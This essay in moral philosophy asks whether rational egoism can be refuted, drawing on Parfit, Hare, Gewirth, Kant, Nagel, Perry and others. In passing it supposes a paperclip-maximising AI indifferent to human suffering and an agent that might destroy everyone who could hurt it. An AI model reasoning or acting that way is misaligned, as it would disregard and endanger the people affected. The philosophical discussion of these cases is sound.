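A rational egoist can accept the agony argument, because he need not think that reasons depend on desires. He thinks that Smith should avoid future agony whether or not Smith wants to. But if the egoist accepts the argument, he can no longer defend his indifference to Jones by saying that he has no desire to help him. Lacking that desire would not show that he has no reason to help, just as lacking a desire to avoid his own future agony would not show that he has no reason to avoid it.

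### What remains of Sidgwick's dualism

Parfit still thought we have some reasons to give ourselves priority. In *On What Matters* he describes partial reasons to care about our own welfare and that of people close to us, and impartial reasons to care about everyone's. When one act would be impartially best and another would be better for ourselves or those close to us, he thinks we often have sufficient reason to do either, meaning that we have no stronger reason to do anything else.

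Sidgwick's dualism had a similar result, but without limits. If each principle is fully rational, Smith would have sufficient reason to avoid a minute's discomfort even if a million people would die as a result. Sidgwick saw no way to weigh what is best from one's own point of view against what is best from the point of view of the universe. Parfit answers that Smith can ask, from his actual point of view, how strong all his reasons are, including his reasons to care about other people. He doesn't have to choose between the two points of view or find a higher one from which to compare them.

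Parfit thinks we can compare partial and impartial reasons, but only very roughly. In the table, Smith might have sufficient reason either to spare himself the burn of 8 or to spare the stranger the burn of 10. If the stranger would die, or if there were a thousand strangers, Smith would have to help. Scheffler's multiplier would set an exact point at which Smith must help, but Parfit doesn't believe there is one.

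Much of the dualism therefore remains. In many conflicts, reason permits Smith either to help or to refuse, as Sidgwick feared. But Parfit rejects the egoist's claim that Smith may refuse no matter how much others stand to lose. He also denies that generosity is ever irrational merely because the generous person loses by it. These are considerable gains, but they depend on our judgement that impartial reasons exist and are sometimes much stronger than our own convenience. Parfit has no argument that would force a strict egoist to accept that judgement.

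Smith may also still sometimes have sufficient reason to act wrongly. Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, a doctoral thesis that Parfit supervised, argues that moral requirements give us reasons regardless of what we want, but reluctantly concludes that these reasons are not always stronger than other reasons.

Parfit's own theory of wrongness, the Triple Theory, combines three approaches that philosophers usually treat as rivals. He proposes that an act is wrong just when it is forbidden by principles that meet three conditions: things would go best if everyone accepted them, they are the only principles everyone could rationally want everyone to accept, and nobody could reasonably reject them. The conditions come, in order, from rule consequentialism, Kant and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Parfit argues that the same principles meet all three.

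Parfit's argument for the Triple Theory depends on his view about partial and impartial reasons. Some people would be worse off if everyone accepted the principles that make things go best. Parfit claims that they could still rationally choose those principles, because their partial reasons would not be strong enough to make the choice irrational. If rational egoism were true, a rich man who would do better under other principles could not rationally choose the best ones. We therefore can't use the Triple Theory to refute egoism, since we have to reject egoism before we can derive the theory.

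## Does universalising a judgement rule out egoism?

Parfit had to reject egoism before he could derive his theory of wrongness. Other philosophers have hoped to refute egoism using universalisability alone, by showing that no selfish judgement can meet the requirement to judge like cases alike.

### A name and a variable

Let $B(x,a,y)$ mean that, of all the acts open to person $x$, act $a$ is the best for person $y$. Let $O(x,a)$ mean that $x$ ought to do $a$, and let $s$ stand for Smith. Two principles that both go by the name of egoism are:

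$$\text{Smith first:}\quad \forall x\,\forall a\,\big[B(x,a,s) \rightarrow O(x,a)\big]$$

$$\text{Each for himself:}\quad \forall x\,\forall a\,\big[B(x,a,x) \rightarrow O(x,a)\big]$$

The principle "Smith first" isn't universalisable because it contains a name. It requires Jones to serve Smith but doesn't require Smith to serve Jones, even if the two men are alike in every general respect. "Each for himself" gives everyone the same instruction because it contains only variables, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that it is universalisable.

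Banning names does little by itself to rule out egoism. Smith could replace $s$ with a description, such as "left-handed plumbers with a scar on the thumb". He would then have to serve any other plumber who fits it, but if there are none, he would still serve only himself. Rawls banned rigged descriptions as well as names, but this does not exclude "each for himself", which contains neither.

### Moore's contradiction

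G. E. Moore thought that "each for himself" contradicts itself. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asks what an egoist can mean by "my own good". Moore accepts that a pleasure can belong to me but denies that its goodness can, any more than a thing can exist for one person only. So if my pleasure is good, it must be good absolutely that I have it, and everyone else has as much reason to aim at it as I do. If it is also the only thing I ought to aim at, it must be the only good. The egoist says the same about every other person's happiness, so he believes that many different things are each the only good thing.

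C. D. Broad replied in 1942, in *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines*, that Moore simply assumed that there is one state of affairs at which everybody ought ultimately to aim. The egoist denies this and thinks there are as many ultimate ends as there are people, so Smith ought to aim at Smith's good and Jones at Jones's. This contradicts Sidgwick's principle that a rational being should aim at good generally, but it isn't self-contradictory. Broad adds that if Moore's argument worked, a similar one would show that extreme altruism, the view that each of us has duties only to other people, is self-contradictory. An extreme altruist thinks Smith should aim at the good of everyone except Smith, and Jones at the good of everyone except Jones, so they again have different ultimate ends. That view may be impractical, but it isn't self-contradictory.

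The egoist can also reject Moore's account of "my own good". A medicine can be safe for Jones and dangerous for Smith without being safe or dangerous absolutely. If "good for" is a relation of this kind, nothing follows from "this is good for Smith" about what Jones should pursue. Moore considers four possible meanings of "good for him", but he explains each in terms of absolute goodness, so he leaves out the relational meaning the egoist needs.

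Broad defended egoism only against the charge of inconsistency, and he thought it was grossly immoral by common-sense standards. But he also thought common-sense morality differed from Moore's view that it never matters in itself whose good we promote. He described the common-sense view as "self-referential altruism", on which we have stronger obligations to our own parents, children and benefactors than to strangers. These obligations are also agent-relative, so if we exclude egoism solely for being agent-relative, we have to exclude the special duties of parents too.

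### Wanting everyone to win

The Australian philosopher Brian Medlin argued in 1957 that the egoist's wants conflict. He held that ultimate moral principles are neither true nor false, and that we use them to express our own attitudes and to produce similar attitudes in other people. Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"*, applies this to an egoist named Brian who tells Tom, Dick and Harry that everyone should look after himself. Brian is expressing a desire to come out on top himself and indifference to the other three. But he is also expressing a desire for Tom to come out on top and indifference to Brian, Dick and Harry, and so on for each of them. Medlin calls this set of attitudes inconsistent, though not contradictory, because Brian has conflicting wants, not conflicting beliefs. We all have some conflicting wants, but Medlin argues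 that people who are told to want incompatible things do not know what to do, so an expression of such wants can't be an ultimate principle of conduct.

The American philosopher John Hospers answered in 1961 that the egoist need only hope that each person *tries* to come out on top, as a spectator might hope for a hard-fought match. This hope is consistent, but it may be a diluted form of egoism, since few egoists care whether their rivals try to win.

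Jesse Kalin gave a better answer in his 1970 essay *In Defense of Egoism*, which distinguishes what the egoist believes other people ought to do from what he wants them to do. A chess player can see that his opponent ought to move her bishop and put his king in check, while hoping that she won't notice. Pojman, in *Egoism and Altruism*, calls this the proper response to Medlin. The distinction also deals with the encyclopedia's example of two people who would each benefit from going to a hockey game with only one seat left. Under egoism, each of them ought to go, but this doesn't imply that both should sit in the seat, because egoism isn't a theory about which overall outcome is best.

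Kalin's chess player would be foolish to point out the bishop move, and an egoist usually has the same reason to keep his principle to himself. He will rarely gain by teaching it to others, blaming people who break it or using it to justify what he has done to them. The encyclopedia entry suggests that this may disqualify egoism as a *moral* theory. If it does, the egoist can fall back on rational egoism. Kalin later defined the position in terms of reasons. *Weak Universal Egoism as a Non-ethical System* explains that he meant each person has conclusive reasons to act in his own interest, not that it is good or desirable for everyone to do so. That claim could be true even if nobody benefits from stating it.

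Kalin's answer works only if someone can judge that another person ought to do something without wanting her to do it. This is clearly possible in chess, but Medlin thought that moral judgements express what we want. If he was right, the egoist can't use "ought" in moral judgements the way a chess player uses it in chess.

Richmond Campbell (1972) tried to find the inconsistency in the obligations themselves. Suppose climbing a mountain is best for Mel and stopping him is best for Nell. According to ethical egoism, Mel ought to climb it and Nell ought to stop him, but they can't both succeed. Campbell thought it self-evident that if two people each ought to do something in the same situation, it must be possible for both to do what they ought to do.

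Tilley (2023), in *On an Alleged Refutation of Ethical Egoism*, gives a counterexample that doesn't involve egoism. If Mel reaches the peak, his proud mother will give two million dollars to good charities. If Nell stops him by taking vital equipment from his backpack, his worried father will give thirty million. Nell could easily do this, but she isn't going to, and Mel knows it. So Mel can do the most good by climbing, and he ought to climb. Nell ought to stop him, because that would do far more good. A utilitarian accepts both judgements, so if Campbell's argument refuted egoism, it would also refute utilitarianism.

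According to Tilley, the consensus has long been that all the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to prove egoism inconsistent failed. Sanford (2021), in *Discrediting Egoism*, considers it "quixotic at best" to try again to refute egoism on its own terms. Gauthier also thought that a lone egoist passes rational scrutiny. In his Tanner Lectures, he argued that the trouble arises when egoists meet, and he blamed their policy of maximising rather than their concern with their own happiness.

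### Mackie's three stages

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie distinguished three stages of universalisation, each more demanding than the last. We can apply them to a rule that people should deal with hot stoves without help. Smith likes this rule because he has quick reflexes, but Brown, who is nearly blind, does not.

At the first stage, Smith has to ignore names. The rule passes, because it applies to Smith and Brown alike.

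At the second stage, Smith has to imagine being in Brown's place, with Brown's eyesight and burns but his own tastes and ideals. Many selfish rules fail here because they appeal only to people who happen to benefit from them. The rule about left-handed plumbers would fail unless Smith were willing to serve such plumbers himself. But if Smith values self-reliance above everything else, he may sincerely say he would want no help even if he were blind.

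At the third stage, Smith has to take on Brown's tastes and values too. Brown doesn't care about self-reliance and would be delighted if somebody shouted a warning. Smith must now look for a rule that is acceptable from both points of view, so what Brown wants begins to count, even if Smith would not want it in Brown's place.

Vickrey's chooser stops at the second stage, while Harsanyi's observer goes on to the third. Mackie doubted that the meaning of moral words could take us to the third stage. He also pointed out that no rule about moral words can constrain someone who decides not to use them.

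An egoist who has learned from Kalin might get through all three stages. He can agree that in Brown's place, with Brown's values, he would badly want a warning, but still deny that Smith would then be obliged to give one. To rule out his egoism, we need to connect what he would want with what he can say people ought to do.

### Hare's universal prescriptivism

The English philosopher R. M. Hare claimed to have found that connection in the meaning of "ought". He developed his theory in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and gave its fullest version in *Moral Thinking* (1981).

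Hare holds that moral judgements are prescriptive. If Smith sincerely judges that he ought to get up, he accepts an instruction to get up, and he will do so if he can. Hare also holds that moral judgements are universalisable, which means that Smith must make the same judgement about all similar cases, including imaginary ones with the roles reversed. So if Smith says that he ought to let Jones burn, he also prescribes that someone should let *him* burn in a case where he has Jones's position, history and preferences.

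Hare then claims that I can't fully know how strongly another person prefers something unless I acquire an equally strong preference about what should happen to me if I were in that person's position, with those preferences. Suppose Smith says he knows exactly how much Jones wants his pain to stop, but doesn't mind whether the same pain would stop if he were the one who had it. Hare would say that Smith hasn't really imagined the pain. The claim doesn't imply that Smith will feel sorry for Jones. A torturer may know precisely what his victim feels and enjoy causing it, provided that he would object to the same treatment in the victim's place. Hare's claim is therefore narrower than the claim that knowing about someone's suffering gives us a motive to relieve it.

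Hare's own example is a driver who wants to move a bicycle so that he can park his car. The owner of the bicycle would prefer him to leave it alone. With invented numbers for the strength of their preferences, his reasoning goes as follows:

1. The driver's preference for moving the bicycle has a strength of 5, and the cyclist's preference for leaving it has a strength of 2.
2. When the driver fully understands the cyclist's preference, he acquires a preference of strength 2 that nobody should move the bicycle in the imaginary case where he is the cyclist.
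3. If he judges that he ought to move the bicycle, he prescribes moving it in both the real case and the imaginary one.
4. He now has a preference of 5 in favour of that prescription and a preference of 2 against it. He can treat them like two conflicting desires of his own, so the stronger one wins and he moves the bicycle.

If there were three bicycles, and each owner had a preference of strength 2, the driver would have preferences adding up to 6 against moving them and should park elsewhere. He should also leave a single bicycle alone if its owner has an injured leg and a preference of strength 8. In general, the driver can accept only the prescription that best satisfies everyone's preferences, weighted by their strength. Hare thus arrives at a form of utilitarianism much like Harsanyi's, but his driver does not have to gamble on who he will be.

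On Hare's theory, a fully informed person with ordinary preferences can't sincerely prescribe "each for himself", even though the principle contains no names and no contradiction. Suppose Jones's preference not to burn his hand has a strength of 10 and Smith's preference for staying in his chair has a strength of 1. To say that he ought to stay in his chair, Smith would have to prescribe that he himself should burn if he were Jones, and he now has a preference of strength 10 against that. Kalin's distinction can't help him, because on Hare's theory he can't judge that someone morally ought to do something while preferring overall that she not do it.

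### The convert, the amoralist and the fanatic

Allan Gibbard (1988), in *Hare's Analysis of "Ought" and its Implications*, calls Hare's claim about knowledge the conditional reflection principle. It is conditional in that it gives the driver a preference only about what should happen *if* he were the cyclist.

Even this may be too strong. Smith knows that if he were drunk he would badly want his car keys, but he now wants his friends to hide them from him if that happens. Hare can reply that only prudent preferences count, and that a drunk man's are imprudent. That reply doesn't obviously cover a religious man who knows that he would stop praying if he lost his faith, and who hopes that somebody would then make him go on, though he may understand perfectly well how much his faithless self would hate it. Hare answered that thinking of a person as *me* already means partly siding with that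 person's preferences. But then the religious man's concern for his faithless self comes from the word "me" rather than from his knowledge, and a critic may doubt that we have to use the word that way about imaginary people with our opponents' values.

If we grant the principle, the driver still has no conflict until he makes a moral judgement. He wants to move the bicycle in front of him, and he wants nobody to move it in an imaginary case where he owns it. He can have both wishes because they concern different situations. They conflict only when he looks for a single prescription to cover both. An amoralist, who never asks what he morally ought to do, needs no such prescription and can simply move the bicycle.

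Hare accepted that the amoralist is consistent, but offered him practical advice. He argued that even if we raised a child purely for the child's own good, we would raise the child to be moral, because the easiest way to seem honest is to be honest. This argument resembles Hobbes's answer to the Foole and has the same weakness when cheating is safe and profitable. A rational egoist can escape in nearly the same way as the amoralist, by saying that Smith has most reason to stay in his chair without prescribing this to anyone.

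The fanatic troubled Hare more. He imagined a Nazi so committed to killing Jews that he would want to die himself if he discovered that he was Jewish. In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare conceded that logic could not defeat this man, but took comfort that such people are rare. In *Moral Thinking*, he treated the man's ideal as one more preference. If a hundred victims each had a preference for living of strength 10, and the Nazi fully understood those preferences, he would acquire preferences against killing them that added up to 1,000. To persist, he would need a stronger preference for killing them. Hare didn't believe that any real person has one, but he accepted that if someone did, the killings would be right. Many people will think that the killings would be wrong however intensely the Nazi wanted them. This is a serious objection to Hare's utilitarianism, but it doesn't support egoism, since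 the fanatic is willing to die for his ideal.

### Gewirth's argument from agency

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth wanted an argument that would work on the amoralist too. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he starts from the fact that the amoralist, like everyone else, does things for a purpose. In outline, he thinks that any agent must reason like this:

1. I act for purposes that seem good to me.
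2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and a basic level of well-being to pursue them.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
5. The reason I have this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. So I must grant the same right to every other agent with purposes.

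Step 6 relies on universalisability, and few people who accept the earlier steps object to it. Critics mostly attack the move from what I need to what others owe me. Bernard Williams objected that I can want people to leave me alone, and fight them if they don't, without thinking they are obliged to. Gewirth answers that if I deny that others ought to leave me alone, I accept that they *may* take away my freedom, which is inconsistent with saying that I *must* have it. But a chess player can consistently say that he must keep his king safe and that his opponent may attack it, because "must" refers to what he needs in order to win and "may" to what the rules allow.

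Gewirth says that the right in step 4 is at first only prudential, in the sense that the agent claims it from his own point of view. Let $O_i(p)$ mean that, judged by the purposes of person $i$, it ought to be the case that $p$. If $j$ stands for Jones, Smith's claim and its universalised form are:

$$O_s(\text{others leave } s \text{ alone})$$

$$\forall i:\ O_i(\text{others leave } i \text{ alone})$$

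Smith must therefore admit that Jones has as good a basis for making a claim as he has. But to derive rights that Smith has to respect, Gewirth needs $O_s(\text{others leave } j \text{ alone})$, which doesn't follow. From "I must claim" we can infer that everyone must claim, but not that others must grant what anyone claims. Deryck Beyleveld defended Gewirth at length in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), but most philosophers remain unconvinced.

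The argument has more force against someone who is indignant when people interfere with him, for the reason Korsgaard gave when she discussed resentment.

### Kant and the refusal to help

Immanuel Kant's universal law test is whether an agent could will to act on a principle in a world where everybody acted on it. Kant called this principle a maxim, which includes both the act and the agent's purpose. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he discusses a prosperous man who sees that others need help and asks what that has to do with him. Kant grants that humanity could survive if everyone thought this way. But he argues that the man can't will such a world, because he will sometimes need help and would have deprived himself of any hope of getting it.

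Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, has turned this into a formal proof, as part of a logic intended for AI systems that can evaluate the reasons for an act as well as the act itself. An agent called Karli adopts the maxim "I will not help others in order to have time for leisure". Slightly simplified, the proof runs:

1. Everyone wills to have time for leisure.
2. So if Karli's maxim were a universal law, nobody would ever help anybody, and nobody would help Karli.
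3. No rational agent can be alive unless someone else helps them.
4. So in willing the universal law, Karli wills a world in which she is not alive.
5. Nobody can will anything without being alive, so in willing her maxim Karli also wills that she is alive.
6. She therefore wills a contradiction, and her maxim is impermissible.

The premise about needing help does the work. In symbols, it is

$$\forall a:\ \text{Alive}(a) \rightarrow \exists b\,\big[b \neq a \,\wedge\, \text{Helps}(b,a)\big].$$

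Without this premise, we can't infer that Karli wouldn't exist in a world without help, and the contradiction disappears. A species of self-sufficient creatures could consistently will universal indifference. Olson defends the premise by noting that we need people to feed us as infants and doctors when we are ill. These are facts about human beings, so the duty to help doesn't follow from the form of a universal law alone.

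The formula also leaves out time. Karli is an adult, and nobody can take back the care she had as a baby. If universal indifference began tomorrow, she might live comfortably for years, so the premise has to mean that she will need help again. Olson also needs the demanding rule that anyone who wills something wills everything it entails. A woman who drives to work knows she will wear down her tyres, but it would be odd to say she wills this. Karli might say she wills a world in which people keep their leisure, and only accepts that it would be dangerous for her.

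More importantly, Karli's maxim is never to help others, whereas the egoist's is to help them when this benefits him. If everybody acted on the egoist's maxim, doctors would still treat patients for a fee, and some parents would raise children because they enjoyed their company or wanted support in old age. People could get enough help to stay alive, so the premise about needing help would produce no contradiction. An egoist can also admit that a world of people like him would be bad for those with nothing to offer, and still will it consistently if he expects always to have something to trade.

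Olson's proof gives Karli a duty to help, but a very limited one. She can fulfil it by helping one person once, because her maxim is then no longer to help nobody. Kantians call this kind of duty imperfect, because it requires us to help sometimes without specifying whom or how much. The formula for the duty also keeps the purpose of the original maxim, so Karli must help someone *in order to have time for leisure*. Kant thought we should make other people's ends our own, but Karli could fulfil her duty without caring about anyone else.

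## Is it a mistake to single oneself out?

An egoist like Smith can follow a rule that applies to everyone and still seem to overlook the fact that Jones is as real as he is and that a burn hurts Jones just as much. If Smith believes this and stays in his chair anyway, has he made a mistake, or does he only lack a desire that most people have?

### The practical solipsist

A solipsist believes he is the only conscious being. In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Nagel argued that egoists commit themselves to something similar in practice, even if they would deny it.

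When Smith thinks "I have a reason to move my hand", the thought normally gets him to move it. He can also take what Nagel calls the impersonal standpoint, from which he describes everyone in the kitchen, himself included, without saying which of them he is. He then judges only that the man leaning on the stove has a reason to move his hand. Nagel held that both judgements concern the same facts, so someone who really sees himself as one person among others should find the same motivation in both. If only the "I" judgement moves Smith, his thinking is split in a way Nagel calls dissociation. According to Nagel, agent-relative reasons always produce this split, because a reason that is only for Smith doesn't motivate someone who has set aside the fact that he is Smith. Agent-neutral reasons avoid it, but they would require Smith to care about Jones's hand too.

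The American philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon took this argument apart in 1974. Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, sets out Sturgeon's reconstruction, which is roughly as follows:

1. If Smith accepts reasons that hold only for him, his impersonal judgements about reasons will not move him as his "I" judgements do.
2. He must then think that some of what he says about himself with "I" cannot be said impersonally.
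3. So he must think that there is something irreducibly special about himself, which is a form of solipsism.

In Sturgeon's baseball counterexample, a man believes that the runner on first base has a reason to try to steal second. He can say this without using "I", and he can think that the reason belongs to the runner alone. If he also knows that *he* is the runner, the judgement will motivate him, so there is no split.

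Nagel could object that the man has cheated by using his knowledge of who he is, which the impersonal standpoint excludes. But Sturgeon thinks Nagel also has to assume that a judgement about reasons moves a person only if he recognises that it is about his own reasons, or can infer something about them from it. If the impersonal standpoint prevents him from recognising himself, no impersonal judgement can move anyone. Altruists as well as egoists would then fail Nagel's test, and Nagel would have to admit that "I" adds something.

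Step 3 is also doubtful. Suppose a committee agrees that somebody ought to take the minutes, and one member feels no urge to do it until the chair points at her. The impersonal judgement doesn't motivate her, but that is no reason to think she doubts that her colleagues exist.

Nagel originally claimed that agent-relative reasons are legitimate only if they derive from agent-neutral ones, but he retreated from this in stages. In a postscript that Korsgaard quotes, he says the argument shows only that an agent-neutral reason corresponds to every agent-relative one, and that the agent-relative reasons may keep some independent force. Smith might then have two reasons to protect his own hand and one to protect Jones's. By the time of *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel no longer believed that every agent-relative reason has an agent-neutral counterpart. Thomas says Nagel abandoned the argument because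 of Sturgeon's objections, while Korsgaard believes he changed his mind because of Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarianism leaves people too little room for the projects and attachments that make them who they are.

### Would complete knowledge make us care?

Perhaps Smith accepts that Jones's pain is real but doesn't know what it is like, and would help if he did. The British philosopher David Pearce defended a similar idea in an online debate with the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Their example was Jane, who eats a burger although the cow's preference not to die was much stronger than Jane's preference for beef. On the usual definition in decision theory, Jane is rational if her choices serve her goals, whatever those goals are. Pearce thought she was irrational. Each of us seems to be at the centre of the world, and he called this an illusion that evolved because it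 helped our ancestors reproduce. He thought that someone who represented every point of view accurately would lose the illusion and weigh all preferences impartially. He compared a disagreement between two such beings to a fist fight between two people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel on their own bodies the touches they see on others.

Yudkowsky answered that Jane has no false beliefs about being special. She may correctly predict how the cow will feel and still choose the burger. He compared her to a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only ultimate goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand human suffering well enough to predict everything people say and do about it, but its ultimate goal would not involve that suffering.

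Pearce could reply that prediction isn't enough, because Jane also has to know what the cow's fear feels like. He thought people who enjoy watching an animal squirm misrepresent its experience, because their own pleasure colours how they represent its panic, which isn't pleasant for the animal. Another participant imagined a "cow satan" who has lived through the slaughter of a cow in every detail but gives the cow's preference zero weight. Pearce doubted that such a creature was possible.

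Yudkowsky, who had once held a view like Pearce's, suggested that happiness seems compelling in itself because the feeling includes our brain's own record of being motivated. When we imagine another mind that fully understands our happiness, we imagine it with the same record, and so we imagine it being moved. But a mind built differently could have the information without the motivation. Pearce objected that heroin is said to produce bliss without desire, so the feeling can't simply be a record of motivation. This example also counts against Pearce's own view, because if a person can feel bliss without desire, it is harder to insist that anyone who represents another's feelings must be moved by them.

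Even if Smith felt Jones's pain exactly, he might not care about Jones, because he would now have a pain of his own to get rid of. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, imagines a machine that makes everyone miserable while convincing its user that they all feel wonderful. An agent that automatically feels whatever others seem to feel, and cares only about its own feelings, would switch the machine on.

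### From one's own suffering to everyone's

A bolder argument aims to show that *any* conscious agent would act morally if it had enough knowledge. Its main steps are:

1. An agent that can feel good or bad learns to form reliable beliefs and act on them, because this usually brings better experiences.
2. It learns from its own case what suffering is like, and learns that others suffer too.
3. It can then see that suffering is worth preventing before the suffering happens, by thinking about it.
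4. The same thinking applies when the suffering will be someone else's, so the agent acts to prevent that as well.

A thought experiment supports the last step. You learn that you will suffer terribly unless you push a button, and you push it. You then learn that a stranger will suffer unless you push another button, and that you will feel no guilt or sympathy if you don't. Most people would push this button too. You weren't in pain either time, so both decisions seem to rest on the same judgement about suffering.

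Critics object that step 4 moves from "bad for me" to "bad, whoever feels it", as Harris's argument did. The agent may conclude only that it should avoid suffering itself, perhaps by destroying everyone who could hurt it. The thought experiment doesn't help much to answer this objection, because most people who try it already care about strangers. A defender of the argument replied that the agent could learn other lessons from other experiences, and that an agent rewarded for selfishness might need more time or guidance. But this shows only that knowledge *can* lead to morality, not that enough knowledge always does, as originally claimed.

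The argument also appeals to doubt. An agent may suspect that nothing matters, but if that is true, it loses nothing by acting as if suffering matters. So even a small chance that suffering matters is enough reason to act as if it does. An egoist does have something to lose, because he thinks his own suffering matters. Suppose he gives a probability of $c$ to the view that Jones's welfare counts as much as his own, and otherwise thinks that only his own counts. Then $c$ plays the same role as the weight $\alpha$ that a partial agent gives to others, so he should give up 1 unit to spare Jones a burn of 10 if $c$ is greater than one tenth. This is a good reason for an unsure egoist to be less selfish, at least if he is willing to weigh the two views in this way. It doesn't apply to an egoist who is certain, or to a paperclip maximiser, which isn't trying to find out what matters.

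### Evidence from psychopathy

People with psychopathy can often tell what others feel but seem to care little about it. Decety and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 121 male prisoners as they looked at pictures of bodily injuries. The 37 with high psychopathy scores showed a typical response to pain when they imagined the injuries happening to themselves, but an atypical one when they imagined them happening to someone else. The higher the men scored on the emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy, the weaker their response to the other person's pain was in the amygdala and insula, two regions involved in emotion.

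But psychopaths may be able to respond to others' experiences and simply not do so. Meffert and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, showed videos of emotional hand interactions to 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 controls. The offenders had weaker responses in brain regions involved in having such experiences themselves. When the researchers told both groups to empathize with the people in the videos, the difference shrank markedly.

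These results suggest that someone can know what an injury is like for himself without automatically responding to the same injury in others. They don't settle the dispute, because brain activity isn't a wish to help, and neither study tested complete knowledge of another person's pain. Pearce could say that the offenders' weak responses show how incomplete their knowledge was. But if he counts knowledge as complete only when it motivates, his claim becomes true by definition and no longer gives Jane or Smith a reason to change.

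### Knowing which one is me

Yudkowsky's Jane could know everything about the cow and about herself, but she also has to know that she is Jane, which is an unusual kind of knowledge.

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time he went around the counter. Finally he realised he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged his cart only when he came to believe "*I* am making a mess".

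If we replace "I" in Perry's belief with a name or a description, the belief no longer explains by itself why he stopped. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would explain it only if he also believed that *he* was John Perry. The same is true of times. A professor who wants to be punctual knows that a meeting starts at noon, but sits still until he realises that it starts *now*. Perry calls beliefs about who, where or when one is "locating beliefs".

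In the same year, the American philosopher David Lewis described two gods who know every fact about what their world is like. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares this kind of ignorance to having a complete map with no "you are here" arrow. If the gods found out who they were, they would learn something, but it would not be a new fact about what their world is like.

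Some philosophers deny that first-person beliefs are a special kind. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the whole topic is an illusion. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that "I" is essential in the sense he meant. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, egoists and altruists both have to find out which hand they can move.

Thomas tries to revive Nagel's argument by denying that "I am Smith" can give Smith a reason. He imagines an impersonal observer who knows everything about everyone's experience and controls everyone's actions. The observer has no reason to favour Smith over Jones, since it knows both are equally real. If it jumped into Smith's mind, it would feel like Smith, but it already knows that Smith feels like Smith. Thomas concludes that it would learn nothing, so it couldn't acquire a reason to put Smith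 first.

Lewis's gods are a problem for this argument. They too know what it is like to be each of them, but it seems clear that each would learn something if it found out which god it was. Thomas has a partial reply. Suppose the observer controls only one body and discovers that it can wiggle Smith's toes. It needs this information to decide what to do, but it need not favour Smith as a result. So we can use "this one is me" to work out which body we control without using it to decide whose welfare counts.

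The distinction shows that Perry's examples don't support egoism. If a bear attacks John while David watches, John should curl up and David should run for help, even if they care equally about John. So an impartial person also needs to know which of them he is to know what to do.

But it doesn't show that it would be wrong for Smith to use the same knowledge to decide whose welfare counts. The observer isn't Smith, so it lacks Smith's special reason. An egoist would expect this, since he thinks such reasons belong to particular people. To conclude that Smith has no special reason either, Thomas has to assume that the observer could share every reason, which the egoist denies.

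### Is there a false belief?

Suppose a self-indexed Smith and an impartial Smith are in identical kitchens. They agree that Jones is conscious, that his burn would hurt as much as their own, and that they are Smith and not Jones. Only the impartial Smith gets up to help Jones. If they disagree about anything, it is about what they have reason to do.

Pearce was right that self-concern often distorts our beliefs. People convince themselves that they did most of the housework, or that a stranger's pain can't be that bad, and better knowledge would correct this. But a preference can depend on one's position without any distortion. A hiker who thinks the nearest tree is taller than a distant mountain is wrong, but she can want to sit under the nearest tree without misjudging its size. Similarly, Smith can care more about his own burn than about Jones's without making the mistake of thinking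 it is more painful because it is his.

If Nagel is right that pain is bad, period, the egoist falsely believes that Jones's burn gives him no reason to act. But this belief is about reasons, and we can't show that it is false just by pointing out that Jones is real.

### Is it simpler to care about everyone?

A preference might be arbitrary without involving a false belief. Leuenberger offers one way to make the charge precise, using algorithmic probability, a theory that treats short computer programs as more likely than long ones. He assumes that a random program produces our mental states, and that a rational agent gives weight to future mental states according to how probable they are given its present one. If $a$ is the agent's present state, $b$ is another state and $u(b)$ is how good $b$ feels, the agent should maximise

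$$V(a) = \sum_b w(b \mid a)\,u(b), \qquad \text{where roughly} \qquad w(b \mid a) \propto 2^{-K(b \mid a)}.$$

Here $K(b \mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $b$ from $a$. Each extra bit of length halves the weight. The formula doesn't require $b$ to belong to the same person as $a$, so Smith might have to give weight to Jones's experiences too.

How much weight Smith should give them depends on the programs. Leuenberger compares the average weight that people's present states give to other people's later states with the weight they give to their own later states. He thinks egoism is more rational if the ratio is close to 0, and utilitarianism if it is close to 1. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, and he leaves it to future research to approximate the ratio. The theory also gives more weight to minds that resemble the agent's own, which isn't impartial. Smith might have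 to favour a person who thinks as he does over an equally unhappy stranger who doesn't.

Leuenberger also considers an agent that values its own pleasure but counts everyone else's as bad. He replies that a utility function which treats one agent differently has to contain information about that agent, so we should expect it to be more complex than one that treats all agents alike. By Occam's razor, we should choose the simpler one. The same reasoning would count against a self-indexed function, which also has to single someone out.

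It isn't clear that a self-indexed function is more complex. Picking one person from a numbered list of 8 billion takes about 33 bits, since $2^{33}$ is roughly 8.6 billion, and describing a human mind takes far more. Smith may not even need a list. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, compares selfishness to an instruction to read the data at a certain position on "this" computer. That short instruction works on every machine but picks out different data on each. A self-indexed function can likewise be written as "maximise the welfare of whoever has this function", without describing anyone. An impartial function has to specify which things have welfare and how to compare them, which may take a much longer program.

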